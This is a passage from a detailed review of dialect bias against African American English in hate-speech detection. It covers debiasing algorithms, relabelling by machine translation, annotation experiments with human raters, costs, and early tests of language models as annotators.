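More fundamentally, the adversary's accuracy at recognising AAE fell by at most about ten points during training, so the encoder's output still carried a good deal of information about dialect. When the researchers kept training to remove more of it, the classifier's accuracy dropped sharply. They concluded that dialect and abusiveness are hard to separate completely. One would expect this if the labels themselves depend on dialect, because a classifier would then need information about dialect to predict them well.

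Iftimie and Zinn (2020), in *Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models*, tested the adversarial method and a similar technique that reverses the adversary's training signal on RoBERTa, a stronger successor to BERT. Neither had much effect when the Founta labels were in roughly their original proportions. The adversarial method lowered the false positive rate for "abusive" on AAE tweets from 8.9% to 8.7%. The researchers then discarded SAE tweets until both dialects had the same mix of labels in the training data. With this data, the method lowered the rate from 10.7% to 8.6%, but the share of tweets wrongly classified as "hateful" rose from 1.5% to 4.4% for AAE and from 2.3% to 5.8% for SAE. The difference between the dialects narrowed on some measures partly because the classifier had become worse on SAE. When Iftimie and Zinn merged "abusive" and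 "hateful" into one label, the gains disappeared.

### Ensembles and data filters

Zhou and colleagues skipped adversarial training because of its small gains and tried two other approaches on the Founta data, again with RoBERTa.

One was an ensemble with a "bias-only" model, which sees nothing of a tweet except its estimated dialect. During training, the ensemble combines this model's prediction $b$ with the prediction $p$ of a full model that reads the text:

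$$\hat{p} = \text{softmax}(\log p + g(x) \log b)$$

The learned function $g(x)$ sets how much the bias-only prediction counts for each tweet. If dialect alone predicts the label, the full model has little left to learn from that tweet, so it should rely more on other features. After training, the researchers discard the bias-only model and use only the full model.

The other approach was to filter the training data with two existing methods, AFLite and DataMaps. AFLite repeatedly trains sets of simple classifiers and drops the tweets that most of them get right, on the theory that such tweets contain a superficial clue. DataMaps tracks a model's confidence in the correct label during training. Tweets are "easy" if confidence stays high, "hard" if it stays low, and "ambiguous" if it fluctuates. Zhou and colleagues trained a classifier on each kind, always keeping a third of the data and the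 original proportion of toxic labels. For comparison, they also trained one on a random third.

The table includes the relabelling experiment. "Correlation" is the correlation between a toxic label and the probability of AAE in the training data. The last two columns compare how often the classifier flags tweets by African American and white users, based on 12,000 tweets by users who had reported their race.

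| Training method | Correlation | F1 | AAE false positive rate | Gap between authors, in points | Ratio between authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.408 | 92.33 | 16.84% | 5.37 | 1.74 |
| Ensemble with dialect-only model | – | 92.26 | 16.07% | 5.06 | 1.67 |
| Random third | 0.403 | 92.18 | 16.67% | 4.96 | 1.60 |
| AFLite | 0.358 | 91.94 | 16.84% | 4.33 | 1.59 |
| DataMaps, ambiguous | 0.297 | 92.45 | 15.99% | 5.42 | 1.80 |
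| DataMaps, hard | 0.288 | 92.61 | 13.71% | 5.31 | 1.84 |
| DataMaps, easy | 0.535 | 91.94 | 19.46% | 7.83 | 1.94 |
| Relabelled AAE tweets | 0.345 | 91.64 | 12.69% | 3.67 | 1.53 |

The ensemble made little difference. Training on the hard tweets was the best of the purely algorithmic methods, cutting the AAE false positive rate by three points and raising F1 a little. But it barely narrowed the gap between African American and white authors, and the ratio between them got worse. AFLite narrowed that gap but didn't lower the AAE false positive rate. Training on a random third of the data also narrowed the gap, although random selection shouldn't reduce bias. The figures for authors don't include any measure of variation between training runs, so the smaller differences may well be noise.

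Zhou and colleagues also tried to stop classifiers from relying on swear words. A standard classifier flagged 65% of the harmless tweets that contained one. An ensemble with a model that used only swear words reduced this to 44%, but F1 fell from 92.3 to 85.6. It is unclear how much of that drop reflects worse classification, because if annotators labelled friendly swearing as toxic, a classifier that correctly left it unflagged would lose F1. The researchers did find apparent mistakes in the test labels, including a tweet marked toxic in which the writer only complains about being annoying.

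The approaches worked even less well on the Davidson data. Of the tweets that DataMaps classed as easy, 99.7% were toxic, which left hardly any harmless examples to learn from. The ensemble lowered the AAE false positive rate from 24.8% to 22.9%, a change that could come from two tweets.

### Relabelling by translation

Zhou and colleagues relabelled tweets on the assumption that a tweet in African American English should have the same toxicity label as a tweet with the same meaning in Standard American English. If a toxic label disappears when the dialect changes, the annotators were probably reacting to the dialect.

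1. Take the training tweets that are labelled toxic and whose most probable dialect is AAE. There are 8,260 of them.
2. Give each tweet to GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, together with four example translations from a linguist's work on AAE. One turns "I saw his ass yesterday" into "I saw him yesterday". GPT-3 then writes an SAE version of the tweet.
3. Run two toxicity classifiers on the translation. One learned from the original Founta data, the other from the translated tweets.
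4. If either classifier judges the translation harmless, change the label of the original AAE tweet to "harmless". This happened to 954 tweets, or 12%.
5. Train a new RoBERTa classifier on the original tweets with the changed labels.

The false positive rate for AAE tweets was about a quarter lower than with standard training (12.69% instead of 16.84%). The gap in flagging rates between African American and white users fell from 5.37 to 3.67 percentage points, mostly because the classifier flagged fewer tweets by African American users (10.6% instead of 12.6%). It also flagged slightly fewer tweets by white users. No other method in the comparison did best on both measures.

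F1 fell by 0.7 points, but it was measured against the original test labels. If 12% of the toxic AAE labels in the test set are also wrong, that is roughly 150 tweets. A classifier that correctly labelled all of them non-toxic could lose between one and two points of F1 without making any real mistakes. Zhou and colleagues warn that F1 is not fully reliable here because a classifier can score better by exploiting the biases in the labels.

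The experiment is still weaker evidence for relabelling than it appears from the table. Relabelling beat the best filter by one percentage point in the AAE false positive rate, but that filter lowered the correlation between toxicity and AAE to 0.288, compared with 0.345 for relabelling. The ratio between authors was 1.53 with relabelling and 1.60 after discarding two thirds of the data at random.

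The experiment also has no control for the direction of the changes. All 954 changes turned toxic AAE labels into harmless ones, which would probably make a classifier more lenient towards AAE even if the tweets had been picked at random. Changing 954 randomly chosen toxic AAE labels would have shown how much of the gain came from choosing the right tweets.

Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changed labels and agreed with 84% of the changes on average. If that rate holds for all 954 changes, about 150 were wrong. The check did not cover the 7,306 toxic AAE labels that stayed the same, some of which were probably also wrong. One tweet tells someone to take a day off, with a swear word for emphasis. GPT-3's translation shortened the swearing and left the rest as it was. The classifiers still labelled it toxic, so the original label stayed. They had been trained on the same annotators'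 labels, so they could correct a label only if the translation removed whatever made them classify the tweet as toxic.

Translation can also hide real insults. GPT-3 translated "Retweet if you f\*ck with this" as "Retweet if you like this", which is accurate because the phrase expresses approval. But a translator that softens language in general would also soften a real insult, which would then lose its toxic label. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that replacing words such as identity terms can change a sentence's meaning. They call the experiment a proof of concept and strongly advise against using the method in practice, because GPT-3's training data probably included few varieties of AAE and the model sometimes produces toxic text itself. They recommend translations written by people, and labels from AAE speakers or experts.

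### Explanation regularisation, MinDiff and a specialist for AAE

Halevy and colleagues tested three more algorithms, all built on BERT, and trained each one ten times on both datasets.

Explanation regularisation limits how much certain words can influence a prediction. It removes a word or phrase from a tweet, measures how much the prediction changes, and penalises large changes during training. Halevy and colleagues applied it to reclaimed group terms and to the AAE construction in which "yo ass" means "you", so that the classifier would have to learn from the surrounding words. MinDiff, a method from Google researchers, penalises a classifier if its scores for AAE and SAE tweets follow different distributions, to make their false positive rates more equal.

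The third algorithm is the researchers' own ensemble. An ordinary BERT classifier classifies every tweet. If it flags a tweet, the dialect model of Blodgett and colleagues estimates whether the tweet is in AAE, and if so, a specialist classifier makes the final decision. To build the specialist, the researchers trained BERT further on unlabelled AAE tweets and then on the AAE tweets in the labelled dataset. The specialist runs only on tweets that the general classifier has flagged, so it can remove flags but not add them.

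MinDiff did badly. Its F1 on the Founta data averaged 0.43, with a standard deviation of 0.45, and in about half of the runs it seems to have labelled almost nothing as toxic. The other two methods did not harm overall performance. On the Founta data, the ensemble matched BERT's F1 of 0.896 and lowered the AAE false positive rate from 22.9% to 18.3%. On the Davidson data, it lowered the rate from 30.8% to 26.2% at almost the same F1, and one version of explanation regularisation did slightly better, at 24.6%.

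The false positive rate for AAE is calculated from only 17 harmless tweets in the Founta test set and about 13 in the Davidson test set, so the ensemble's improvement in each amounts to less than one tweet per run on average. Averaging over ten runs reduces the variation from training, but all ten runs use the same few test tweets. Halevy and colleagues decline to draw conclusions about false positives from the Davidson data.

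Disparate impact is the ratio between the dialects' rates of "toxic" predictions. It is a steadier measure here because it uses all of the AAE tweets in the test set. On the Founta data, the ensemble labelled AAE tweets toxic 3.24 times as often as SAE tweets, and the annotators had done so about 3.2 times as often. On the Davidson data, both ratios are 1.22. The ensemble therefore reproduced the disparity in the labels almost exactly, even though it had the best disparate impact scores among the accurate classifiers. A classifier that agrees with its labels as often as these do can hardly avoid this. The result also follows from how the specialist learns, since annotators had marked most of its labelled examples as toxic.

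Halevy and colleagues also read all 17 AAE tweets that their ensemble misclassified in one run, apparently on a merged dataset. They decided that the ensemble was right and the label wrong for six of them. Annotators had labelled five of the six toxic, including one about eating cottage cheese three times a day in the ghetto. The sixth was an abusive tweet that annotators had labelled harmless.

They report this as 35.3% of the errors and call the figure a minimum. Neither the decimal place nor the claim of a minimum is justified, because the 95% confidence interval for six cases out of 17 runs from about 14% to 62%, and the researchers made the judgements themselves when their own system benefits from them. The figure also doesn't estimate how many labels in the dataset are wrong. A good classifier tends to disagree with odd labels, so mislabelled tweets should be more common among its errors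 than elsewhere. But a wrong label that the classifier reproduces isn't counted as an error.

In three other errors, the dialect model misclassified tweets as AAE, and the specialist classifier then did not flag them, although the general classifier had done so correctly. Two were racist attacks on Black people. Using a separate, more lenient classifier for AAE can therefore leave its speakers less protected if it also lets through posts by people who imitate or insult them.

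Halevy and colleagues conclude that mitigation alone cannot correct the underlying data, and that relabelling it or creating a less biased dataset is "essential". Their disparate impact figures support the first claim well, but the second is more of an inference, because they did not relabel any data or train a classifier on better labels.

### The case for algorithmic mitigation

The best argument for algorithms is that they can reduce bias with little effort. When Zhou and colleagues trained on the hard tweets, without changing any labels, AAE false positives fell by about three quarters as much as they did with relabelling, and F1 rose. A developer could do this in an afternoon with an existing dataset. Such methods would still be useful with correct labels, because a skewed sample can link AAE to abuse even then.

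An algorithm can sometimes compensate for wrong labels too. *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2019) assumes that correct labels exist but that a biased process has altered some of them. Reweighting the training examples can then undo the bias without identifying which labels are wrong. But to apply this method to hate speech, someone has to specify what an unbiased result would look like. If that means equal rates of toxic labels in both dialects, the method depends on the same unproven assumption as the audits.

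*Mitigating Biases in Toxic Language Detection through Invariant Rationalization* (Chuang, Gao and colleagues, 2021) used the same version of the Founta data as Zhou and colleagues. Its system selects a few words from each tweet and predicts toxicity from those alone. A second predictor receives the same words plus the tweet's dialect. If the dialect improves its predictions, the system has to select different words, until the selected words mean the same thing in every dialect. This lowered the AAE false positive rate from 16.9% to 14.0%, while F1 fell from 91.7 to 91.0. Chuang and colleagues note that relabelling did better, and they expect that combining it with their method would do better still, but they did not test the combination.

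Spliethöver, Menon and Wachsmuth (2024), in *Disentangling Dialect from Social Bias via Multitask Learning to Improve Fairness*, trained a model to recognise AAE alongside its main task, the opposite strategy to hiding dialect from it. They used about 45,000 online posts. The model's false positive rate for offensiveness on AAE posts fell from 37.2% to 35.4%, against about 19% for other posts. Training it instead on four related judgements, such as whether the offence was intentional and whether the post targets a group, lowered the rate further, to 33.1%. Adding dialect to those four raised it to 35.3%. The four judgements therefore helped more than dialect did, but a wide gap between AAE and other posts remained in every version. The researchers acknowledge that they assumed the annotations to be unbiased, and that annotators from outside the African American community may have mistaken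 dialect for offensiveness.

Results from 2025 and 2026 have not changed the earlier conclusions much, partly because they measure other kinds of bias. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) tested a range of methods on comments that mention race, gender or religion. No single method reduced bias on every measure. One method trains BERT on copies of each comment with the group swapped, for example "white" in place of "black". BERT's predictions then depended much less on which race a comment mentioned, but the differences between races in false positive and false negative rates grew. Penalising the model for relying on identity words, much as explanation regularisation does, worked better, and combining this with older methods worked better than either alone. This gives some support for combining approaches, although the study tested only algorithms,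 not corrected labels.

*Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues, 2025) used additional human judgements without changing the labels. Annotators of the HateXplain dataset had marked the words that led them to call a post hateful or offensive, and the researchers trained BERT to focus on those words. The resulting model was better than ordinary BERT at catching toxic posts that mention an identity group, but worse at telling toxic posts from harmless ones when both mention such a group. If annotators misread a reclaimed word, they would presumably also mark it as a reason for the label, so training a model to focus on that word could strengthen the bias.

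*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) is the work closest to Zhou's idea. It uses 2,019 AAE tweets with SAE versions written by people, the kind of translation Zhou and colleagues recommended in place of GPT-3's. The researchers asked language models to rate each version from 1 to 5 on traits such as politeness, aggression and intelligence, and the models rated the AAE versions more negatively. They then trained models to give both versions the score that the SAE version had received. This reduced bias in Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small open model, on several traits, including politeness and calmness, when it rated tweets one at a time, but did not do so consistently when it rated both versions side by side.

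## Annotation experiments on fairer and more consistent relabelling

Zhou and colleagues relabelled AAE tweets automatically by translating them, but recommended that AAE speakers or experts do the relabelling instead. Experiments with human annotators show that new instructions can change many of the labels on AAE tweets, and that a detailed rule can make annotators agree much more often. It is harder to tell whether the new labels are fairer, because none of these experiments had a set of correct labels for comparison.

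### Telling annotators about the dialect

Sap et al. tried a simple change to the task by giving some annotators information about the writer. They sampled 1,351 tweets from the Davidson and Founta datasets by dialect and label, and recruited three separate groups of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site. The control group saw only the text. The dialect group also saw which dialect Blodgett's model had assigned to the tweet, with a note that dialect is a clue to the writer's race. The race group saw the writer's likely race, inferred from the dialect. About three quarters of the workers in each group were white.

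Five workers in each group judged whether each tweet seemed offensive to them and whether it could be offensive to anyone. The table shows their answers for AAE tweets.

| Group | Workers | Offensive to anyone: yes | Maybe | No | Offensive to you: yes | Maybe | No |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 110 | 42.5% | 25.1% | 32.3% | 26.9% | 12.5% | 60.6% |
| Dialect | 143 | 33.1% | 22.7% | 44.1% | 23.2% | 12.8% | 64.0% |
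| Race | 81 | 30.1% | 28.4% | 41.4% | 18.0% | 15.0% | 67.0% |

Sap et al. scored "no" as 0, "maybe" as 0.5 and "yes" as 1. The average for "offensive to anyone" was 0.55 in the control group and 0.44 in both the dialect and race groups. For "offensive to you", it was 0.33 in the control group and 0.25 in the race group. The dialect group's average was also lower than the control group's, but the difference was smaller and not statistically significant. The wording of the question mattered at least as much as the priming. Control workers answered "yes" to "offensive to anyone" 16 percentage points more often than to "offensive to you".

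Sabadin and colleagues conclude from this experiment that part of the problem lies in annotation rather than in the text. This seems right, since all three groups judged the same tweets. But the primed workers may not have understood the tweets any better, because the instructions named the dialect and also hinted at the answers. They said that the "-a" variant of the n-word and the suffix "-ass" are considered harmless in AAE. The race group's instructions included solved examples, one of which used the n-word variant in a complaint about phone calls at work and was labelled "not toxic". They also warned that workers whose answers differed a lot from what the researchers were looking for might get fewer tasks. A worker could have flagged fewer tweets just by following these hints. Sap et al. add that some workers may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced.

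However, the hints were largely accurate, and someone who misreads AAE needs this kind of information. If priming corrects misreadings, ratings should fall for friendly AAE tweets but stay high for AAE tweets that speakers of the dialect find insulting, whereas if it makes people lenient, ratings should fall for both. Sap et al. report a single average for all AAE tweets, so their results are consistent with either explanation. They also did not train a classifier on the new labels.

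Work on emotion offers better evidence of misreading. In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025) had three African American speakers of AAE and nine non-speakers label the emotions in 875 tweets from Los Angeles. The non-speakers' labels depended significantly more on features of AAE that involve swearing, and they saw more disgust than the speakers did in tweets with many AAE features. Nobody had told the speakers to be lenient, and they perceived more emotion than the non-speakers in every other comparison. Three people cannot represent all speakers, and disgust is not the same as toxicity, but the result fits the idea that non-speakers react to the swear words and miss the tone.

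### Personal judgement or a fixed rule

Anyone relabelling a dataset has to decide whether they want annotators' opinions. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two approaches. In descriptive annotation, researchers ask for annotators' personal judgement and treat the labels as a survey of what people believe. In prescriptive annotation, they write down one view of what counts as hateful and ask annotators to apply it whether or not they agree with it. A platform that wants a classifier to enforce its policy needs prescriptive labels. Röttger and colleagues argue that most existing datasets fall in between, so their labels neither record a range of opinions nor apply one standard consistently. They include the Davidson dataset in this group because its short definition of hate speech leaves annotators to guess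 at a writer's intent.

They tested the difference on 200 tweets from that dataset. Half had the label "hate speech" and half did not, and the original annotators had split two to one on every tweet. Sixty annotators in the UK, in three groups of 20, marked each tweet as hateful or not:

- The descriptive group answered whether they personally felt that the post was hateful. On average, two annotators agreed on 73.9% of the tweets, for a kappa of 0.20.
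- The prescriptive group decided whether the post met the criteria for hate speech, using detailed guidelines. They agreed on 93.7%, for a kappa of 0.78.
- The control group had the same question as the prescriptive group but only a one-sentence definition. They agreed on 72.5%, for a kappa of 0.15.

These agreement scores are values of Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators. A short definition produced no more agreement than asking annotators for their opinions. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (Sang and Stanton, 2021) similarly reports that agreement stayed very low in an earlier study by Ross and colleagues, which gave annotators Twitter's definition of hateful conduct. The original instructions for the Davidson and Founta datasets were closer to the control group's instructions than to the full guidelines.

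High agreement does not make a label fair, though. If a guideline told annotators to mark every tweet containing the n-word variant as hateful, they would agree almost perfectly and the bias against AAE would get worse. Röttger and colleagues did not examine dialect, and annotators in the UK probably had little experience with AAE. A written rule does give people a standard they can read and dispute, but Röttger and colleagues warn that it can disregard minority views if marginalised people have no part in writing it.

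### A two-part rule for toxicity

Hou (2024), in *Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity*, wrote a prescriptive rule that is meant to protect casual swearing and non-mainstream varieties such as AAE. Annotators give each tweet a direction score $D$ and an aggression score $A$. The direction score is 1 if the tweet explicitly targets another person or group, and 0 otherwise. Aggression is 0 (none), 1 (mild) or 2 (intense). Then

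$$\text{toxic} \iff D = 1 \text{ and } A \geq 1$$

To find $A$, annotators add up points. An "aggressive item", such as a slur, an insult or a swear word, is worth one point. A "catalyzer", such as an order, a rhetorical question or the word "definitely", is worth half a point. Several expressions of the same type count only once. A total of up to 1 is mild aggression, and anything higher is intense. However, a tweet without an aggressive item always scores 0.

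Hou analyses an AAE tweet labelled "offensive" in the Davidson dataset. It begins "I ain't never seen a b\*tch so obsessed with they n\*gga", and the writer then says they are obsessed too.

1. "B\*tch" and "n\*gga" are both aggressive items. They are of the same type (nouns), so together they earn one point.
2. The tweet contains no catalyzers, so the total is 1 and $A = 1$.
3. The writer isn't attacking anyone, so $D = 0$.
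4. The tweet is not toxic, because $D$ would have to be 1.

The result is sensible, but it does not depend on the words being friendly. The rule counts the n-word variant as aggressive no matter who uses it. One of Hou's annotators explained that usage does not matter for phrases "as long as they are seen as aggressive by some people". Only the direction score therefore protects AAE tweets. A greeting to a friend that uses the same word would get the point for aggression, and its label would depend on whether the annotator thinks addressing the friend counts as targeting him.

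Hou tested the rule on 400 tweets from the Davidson dataset. Two graduate students, one in marketing and one in linguistics, simply answered whether each tweet was toxic or offensive. They agreed on 76.5% of the tweets (kappa 0.52). Two other linguistics students, who trained for five hours each and then applied the rule, agreed on 92.5% (kappa 0.75). On the separate scores, kappa was 0.84 for aggression but only 0.59 for direction, which the AAE example depends on.

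Each method was tested with only one pair of annotators, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the rule from the effects of training and background. The marketing student found much of the AAE hard to understand. Both students who applied the rule said they had little trouble with AAE, and one, though not a native speaker, had studied a collection of AAE texts. Two linguists might well have agreed more than the first pair even without a rule.

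Hou also compared the new labels with the original ones, and kappa was negative for all four annotators. The two who used the rule had kappas of −0.09 and −0.04, although they agreed with the original labels on 75% and 77% of the tweets. Most tweets are labelled toxic in both sets, so chance alone would produce agreement on about 77 to 78%.

Hou takes the result as a sign of underlying differences in how the two sets of labels came about, but the published figures suggest a simpler explanation. Only one set of counts seems to fit all of the kappas and agreement rates. (Swapping "toxic" and "harmless" throughout would give the same kappas, but the agreement on the two separate scores rules that out.) The counts in this table are calculated from the published figures and do not appear in the paper.

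| Labels | Toxic, out of 400 | Toxic, out of the 27 that the comparison treated as originally harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Original, as used in the comparison | 373 | 0 |
| No rule, marketing student | 216 | 19 |
| No rule, linguistics student | 266 | 22 |
| Rule, first annotator | 325 | 26 |
| Rule, second annotator | 329 | 24 |

All four annotators found the 27 supposedly harmless tweets more toxic than the rest. There were also fewer of them than expected. In the full dataset, 16.8% of tweets are labelled "neither" and 5.8% are labelled "hate speech", so a random sample of 400 should contain about 67 harmless tweets and 23 hateful ones. The 27 tweets were probably the hate speech, mistakenly counted as harmless in the comparison. If so, the negative kappa is not evidence about the quality of the original labels.

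In the same counts, annotators who used the rule called more of the tweets toxic (81% and 82%) than those who used their own judgement (54% and 67%). The share in the full dataset is 83%, so relabelling all of it under this rule might change which tweets are labelled toxic but would hardly change how many. The experiment is good evidence that giving annotators a rule and training can produce consistent labels. Because Hou does not report results by dialect, it offers very little evidence that this rule produces fairer labels.

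### In-group annotators

Another option is to choose different annotators. The evidence is mixed for many researchers' assumption that in-group annotators give better labels, partly because most studies recruit by race rather than dialect.

*Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022) reports the largest comparison. Three pools of US workers rated 25,500 comments from news sites: African American, LGBTQ, and a control pool of people who were neither. Each pool gave every comment five ratings. A third of the comments mentioned African Americans, and another third mentioned LGBTQ people.

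The African American and control pools did not differ significantly in how often they called comments toxic. African American raters had about 40% higher odds than control raters of seeing a threat, 6% higher odds of seeing an attack on someone's identity, and 6% lower odds of seeing an insult. The pools disagreed more on individual comments than these averages suggest. Their mean toxicity ratings differed by at least one point on a four-point scale for 12.4% of comments, and 71% of those comments mentioned an identity group. Within that set, the control pool called 7.2% toxic and the African American pool 4.5%. All raters had first passed a screening test that explained their mistakes, which may have made the pools more alike. The comments were not a sample of AAE, so the study does not show how African American raters would judge AAE tweets.

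*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) tested how people rate posts in African American English (AAE). In one study, 641 people in the US rated the same 15 posts, five of them in AAE without any swear words. In the other, 173 people rated 571 posts, some containing swearing or slurs, and each post received six ratings. The researchers expected white annotators to find AAE more offensive than Black annotators did, but found no significant difference in either study. Only about 83 of the 641 participants were Black, so the first study could have missed a small difference. Annotators' beliefs predicted their ratings better than race did. In the second study, conservative annotators and those who valued tradition rated AAE posts as more offensive. Conservatives were also more likely to call AAE posts racist, especially posts containing the n-word variant.

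Race is only a proxy for knowing AAE, and views of the dialect vary among Black Americans. Recruiting annotators who know the dialect would be more direct, but those in the study were not asked whether they did.

Even people from the same community disagree about reclaimed slurs. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked six Black annotators to judge 100 posts containing the n-word or a variant. They decided whether a moderation system should report each post as hate speech, first if the author was Black and then if the author was not. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, was 0.17 in the first case and −0.06 in the second. The annotators had no training or common rule, so this was descriptive annotation. Röttger and colleagues also found low agreement with that approach.

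The annotators were generally less willing to report a post when they imagined that its author was Black. A single label cannot reflect this difference, so even in-group annotators would need to know who wrote a post before labelling it.

*ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset of 6,822 posts built to compare in-group and out-group judgements. It contains 2,520 statements about eight groups, including Black people, Muslims and women, plus 4,302 versions with an invented comment before and after the statement. One language model had written the statements for an earlier dataset, and another wrote the comments. The researchers recruited 828 annotators, and each post received three ratings from members of the group it is about and three from other people.

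In-group and out-group annotators disagreed on 27.5% of the posts. In most of these disagreements, the out-group saw harm where the in-group did not, and the same was true for posts about Black people. For posts about Asian people, the out-group more often missed harm that the in-group saw. *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (Giorgi, Cima and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that annotators' biases vary with the characteristics of the people a post targets. However, some of the disagreement is unrelated to group membership. Agreement on posts about Black people was low overall (an alpha of 0.32), so two sets of three annotators from the same community would also disagree fairly often.

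Suvarna and colleagues then trained classifiers on the different labels, which most annotation studies don't do. They measured accuracy against in-group labels on 669 test posts. A model trained on in-group labels scored 75.2%, one trained on out-group labels 72.3%, and one trained on the majority vote of both 74.9%. The in-group model classified two more posts correctly than the majority-vote model, but it had an advantage because the test labels also came from the in-group.

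These results do not apply directly to AAE, because the posts in *ModelCitizens* are statements about Black people rather than samples of how Black people write. Judging whether a remark about one's community is hurtful takes a different skill from judging whether "his ass" is an insult or just means "him".

### Cost and practical limits

The two annotators who applied Hou's rule spent 7 and 8 hours on 400 tweets, or a little over a minute per tweet, not counting training. The two without a rule took 4 and 4.5 hours. The table uses the slower pace to estimate the cost of having two people relabel the whole Davidson dataset, only its AAE tweets, or the toxic AAE tweets in the Founta dataset. The hourly rate is $16, the minimum that Suvarna and colleagues paid.

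| Tweets to relabel | Number | Hours for two annotators | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, all | 24,783 | 929 | $14,900 |
| Davidson, AAE by Halevy's count | 4,878 | 183 | $2,900 |
| Davidson, AAE by Maronikolakis's count | 8,099 | 304 | $4,900 |
| Founta, toxic AAE by Halevy's count | about 1,060 | 40 | $600 |
| Founta, toxic AAE by Zhou's count | 8,260 | 310 | $5,000 |

These rough estimates are based on the hours two people reported. They exclude training, recruitment, platform fees and time spent settling disagreements, and people with expertise in AAE would probably charge more. With five annotators per tweet, relabelling the full Davidson dataset would take about 2,300 hours and cost $37,000. Even so, money is unlikely to be the main obstacle for a university or a platform.

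Finding suitable annotators may be harder. Dorn and colleagues worked with only three AAE speakers, and four of their twelve annotators were co-authors. Chance and colleagues recruited through organisations for Black, queer and female AI researchers. Of the 54 people who signed up, only 21 finished, even though the task was just 100 posts long and they were offered $45. At Hou's pace, a team of twelve would need about 77 hours per person to relabel the Davidson dataset twice.

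Annotators relabelling the Davidson dataset would spend most of their time reading abuse, since 83% of its tweets have a toxic label. To limit raters' exposure to toxic comments about their own identities, Goyal and colleagues drew no more than 30% of the comments from those that an automatic tool scored as probably toxic. Bringing the Davidson dataset down to 30% would require adding about 44,000 harmless tweets, which would nearly triple the reading. Relabelling only the AAE tweets would shorten the work, but a higher share of the tweets would be labelled toxic, since the original annotators marked almost all AAE tweets that way. It could also introduce a new bias, because the SAE tweets would not get the same careful second look.

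The texts of the Davidson tweets are still available, but Röttger and colleagues note that the dataset's creators did not share when the tweets were posted or any information about who posted them. Nobody can relabel the deleted tweets in the Waseem and Hovy dataset unless someone kept a copy of the texts.

Missing context also limits what careful annotators can do. When Suvarna and colleagues added the invented comments, the in-group and out-group disagreed less about posts on Black people, and some posts that had seemed harmless became toxic. Although invented comments can show that context matters, they cannot restore the conversation around a real tweet. When a tweet's meaning depends on that conversation, the most accurate new label might be "cannot tell", which none of the four Twitter datasets offers. Replacement has an advantage here because researchers can save the conversation around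 the new texts they collect.

### Protection from abuse

One objection is that these changes to annotation could make moderation worse for the Black users they are supposed to help. These users are frequent targets of abuse, and if annotators become less likely to label posts in African American English (AAE) as toxic, they may miss some of that abuse.

In-group annotators were not uniformly lenient, which is somewhat reassuring. In the study by Goyal and colleagues, African American raters reported more threats and identity attacks than the control pool did. In the first study by Sap and colleagues, Black participants found anti-Black posts slightly more offensive than white participants did. Chance and colleagues found that when annotators considered a slur derogatory, the author's group made little difference to whether they would report the post, although the sample was too small for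 statistical significance.

Choosing annotators by their attitudes might reduce both kinds of error. Sap and colleagues gave participants a standard questionnaire on racist beliefs. People with higher scores rated anti-Black posts much less offensive (a correlation of −0.51) and were slightly more likely to call AAE posts racist (0.09). Excluding them should therefore help catch more abuse of Black users, but would probably have only a small effect on how AAE is labelled.

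The objection applies more strongly to methods that base leniency on a writer's apparent dialect. The priming experiment used the same automatic dialect model that led Halevy's ensemble to miss two racist attacks on Black people. Sap et al. let workers tick a box if the prediction looked wrong, a safeguard that the ensemble lacked. Hou's rule has a different weakness, because it requires an explicit target. One of the anti-Black posts that Sap et al. used reads "Where is white history month?" It names no one and contains no slur, so the rule would most likely count it as harmless.

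Abuse written in AAE is the hardest case. When an AAE speaker threatens or insults a Black woman in the dialect, the post should keep its toxic label. Sap and colleagues left out posts that were both anti-Black and in AAE because their meaning was too complex for the study. They also did not report separately on AAE tweets that were real insults. With little extra work, a relabelling project could check whether annotators miss such abuse. AAE speakers would first pick out a few hundred clear insults and threats in the dialect, and the project would mix these in with the other tweets and count how many the annotators call harmless.

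## Tests of language models as annotators

In *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data*, Dang, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026) ran four open models over 240,647 web texts on a single graphics card, taking four to seven hours per model. At that speed, running all four over the Davidson dataset would take a little over two hours, while two people relabelling it at the pace of Hou's annotators would need about 929 hours.

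Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they may have absorbed people's misreadings of African American English (AAE). Most tests so far suggest that they have. A detailed written rule considerably improved one model's labels, but they were still harsher than those of trained human annotators.

### Classifiers trained on machine labels

In *Large Language Model Annotation Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Okpala and Cheng (2025) had GPT-4 (2023) and Llama-3 (2024) label seven hate-speech datasets. They trained classifiers on the machine labels for each dataset, then tested the classifiers on tweets in AAE and Standard American English (SAE). The design resembles that of the 2019 audit by Davidson and colleagues, but with language models instead of human annotators.

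The classifiers assigned AAE tweets to negative categories, such as "hate", "offensive", "abuse" and "racism", more often than SAE tweets. They also had a higher false positive rate on AAE tweets. Labels from these two models therefore did not remove the disparity.

The machine labels were not necessarily worse than the human ones. Classifiers trained on the original labels also flag AAE more often, up to 2.7 times as often in the 2019 audit. Even if machine labels halved that ratio, classifiers would still flag AAE more often. To choose between the two sets of labels, a developer needs to know how large the gap is with each, measured on the same tweets.

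Some of the disparity may also come from the keyword sampling, which machine relabelling leaves unchanged. Researchers can isolate the effect of the labelling by giving a model the same content in both dialects.

### The same content in two dialects

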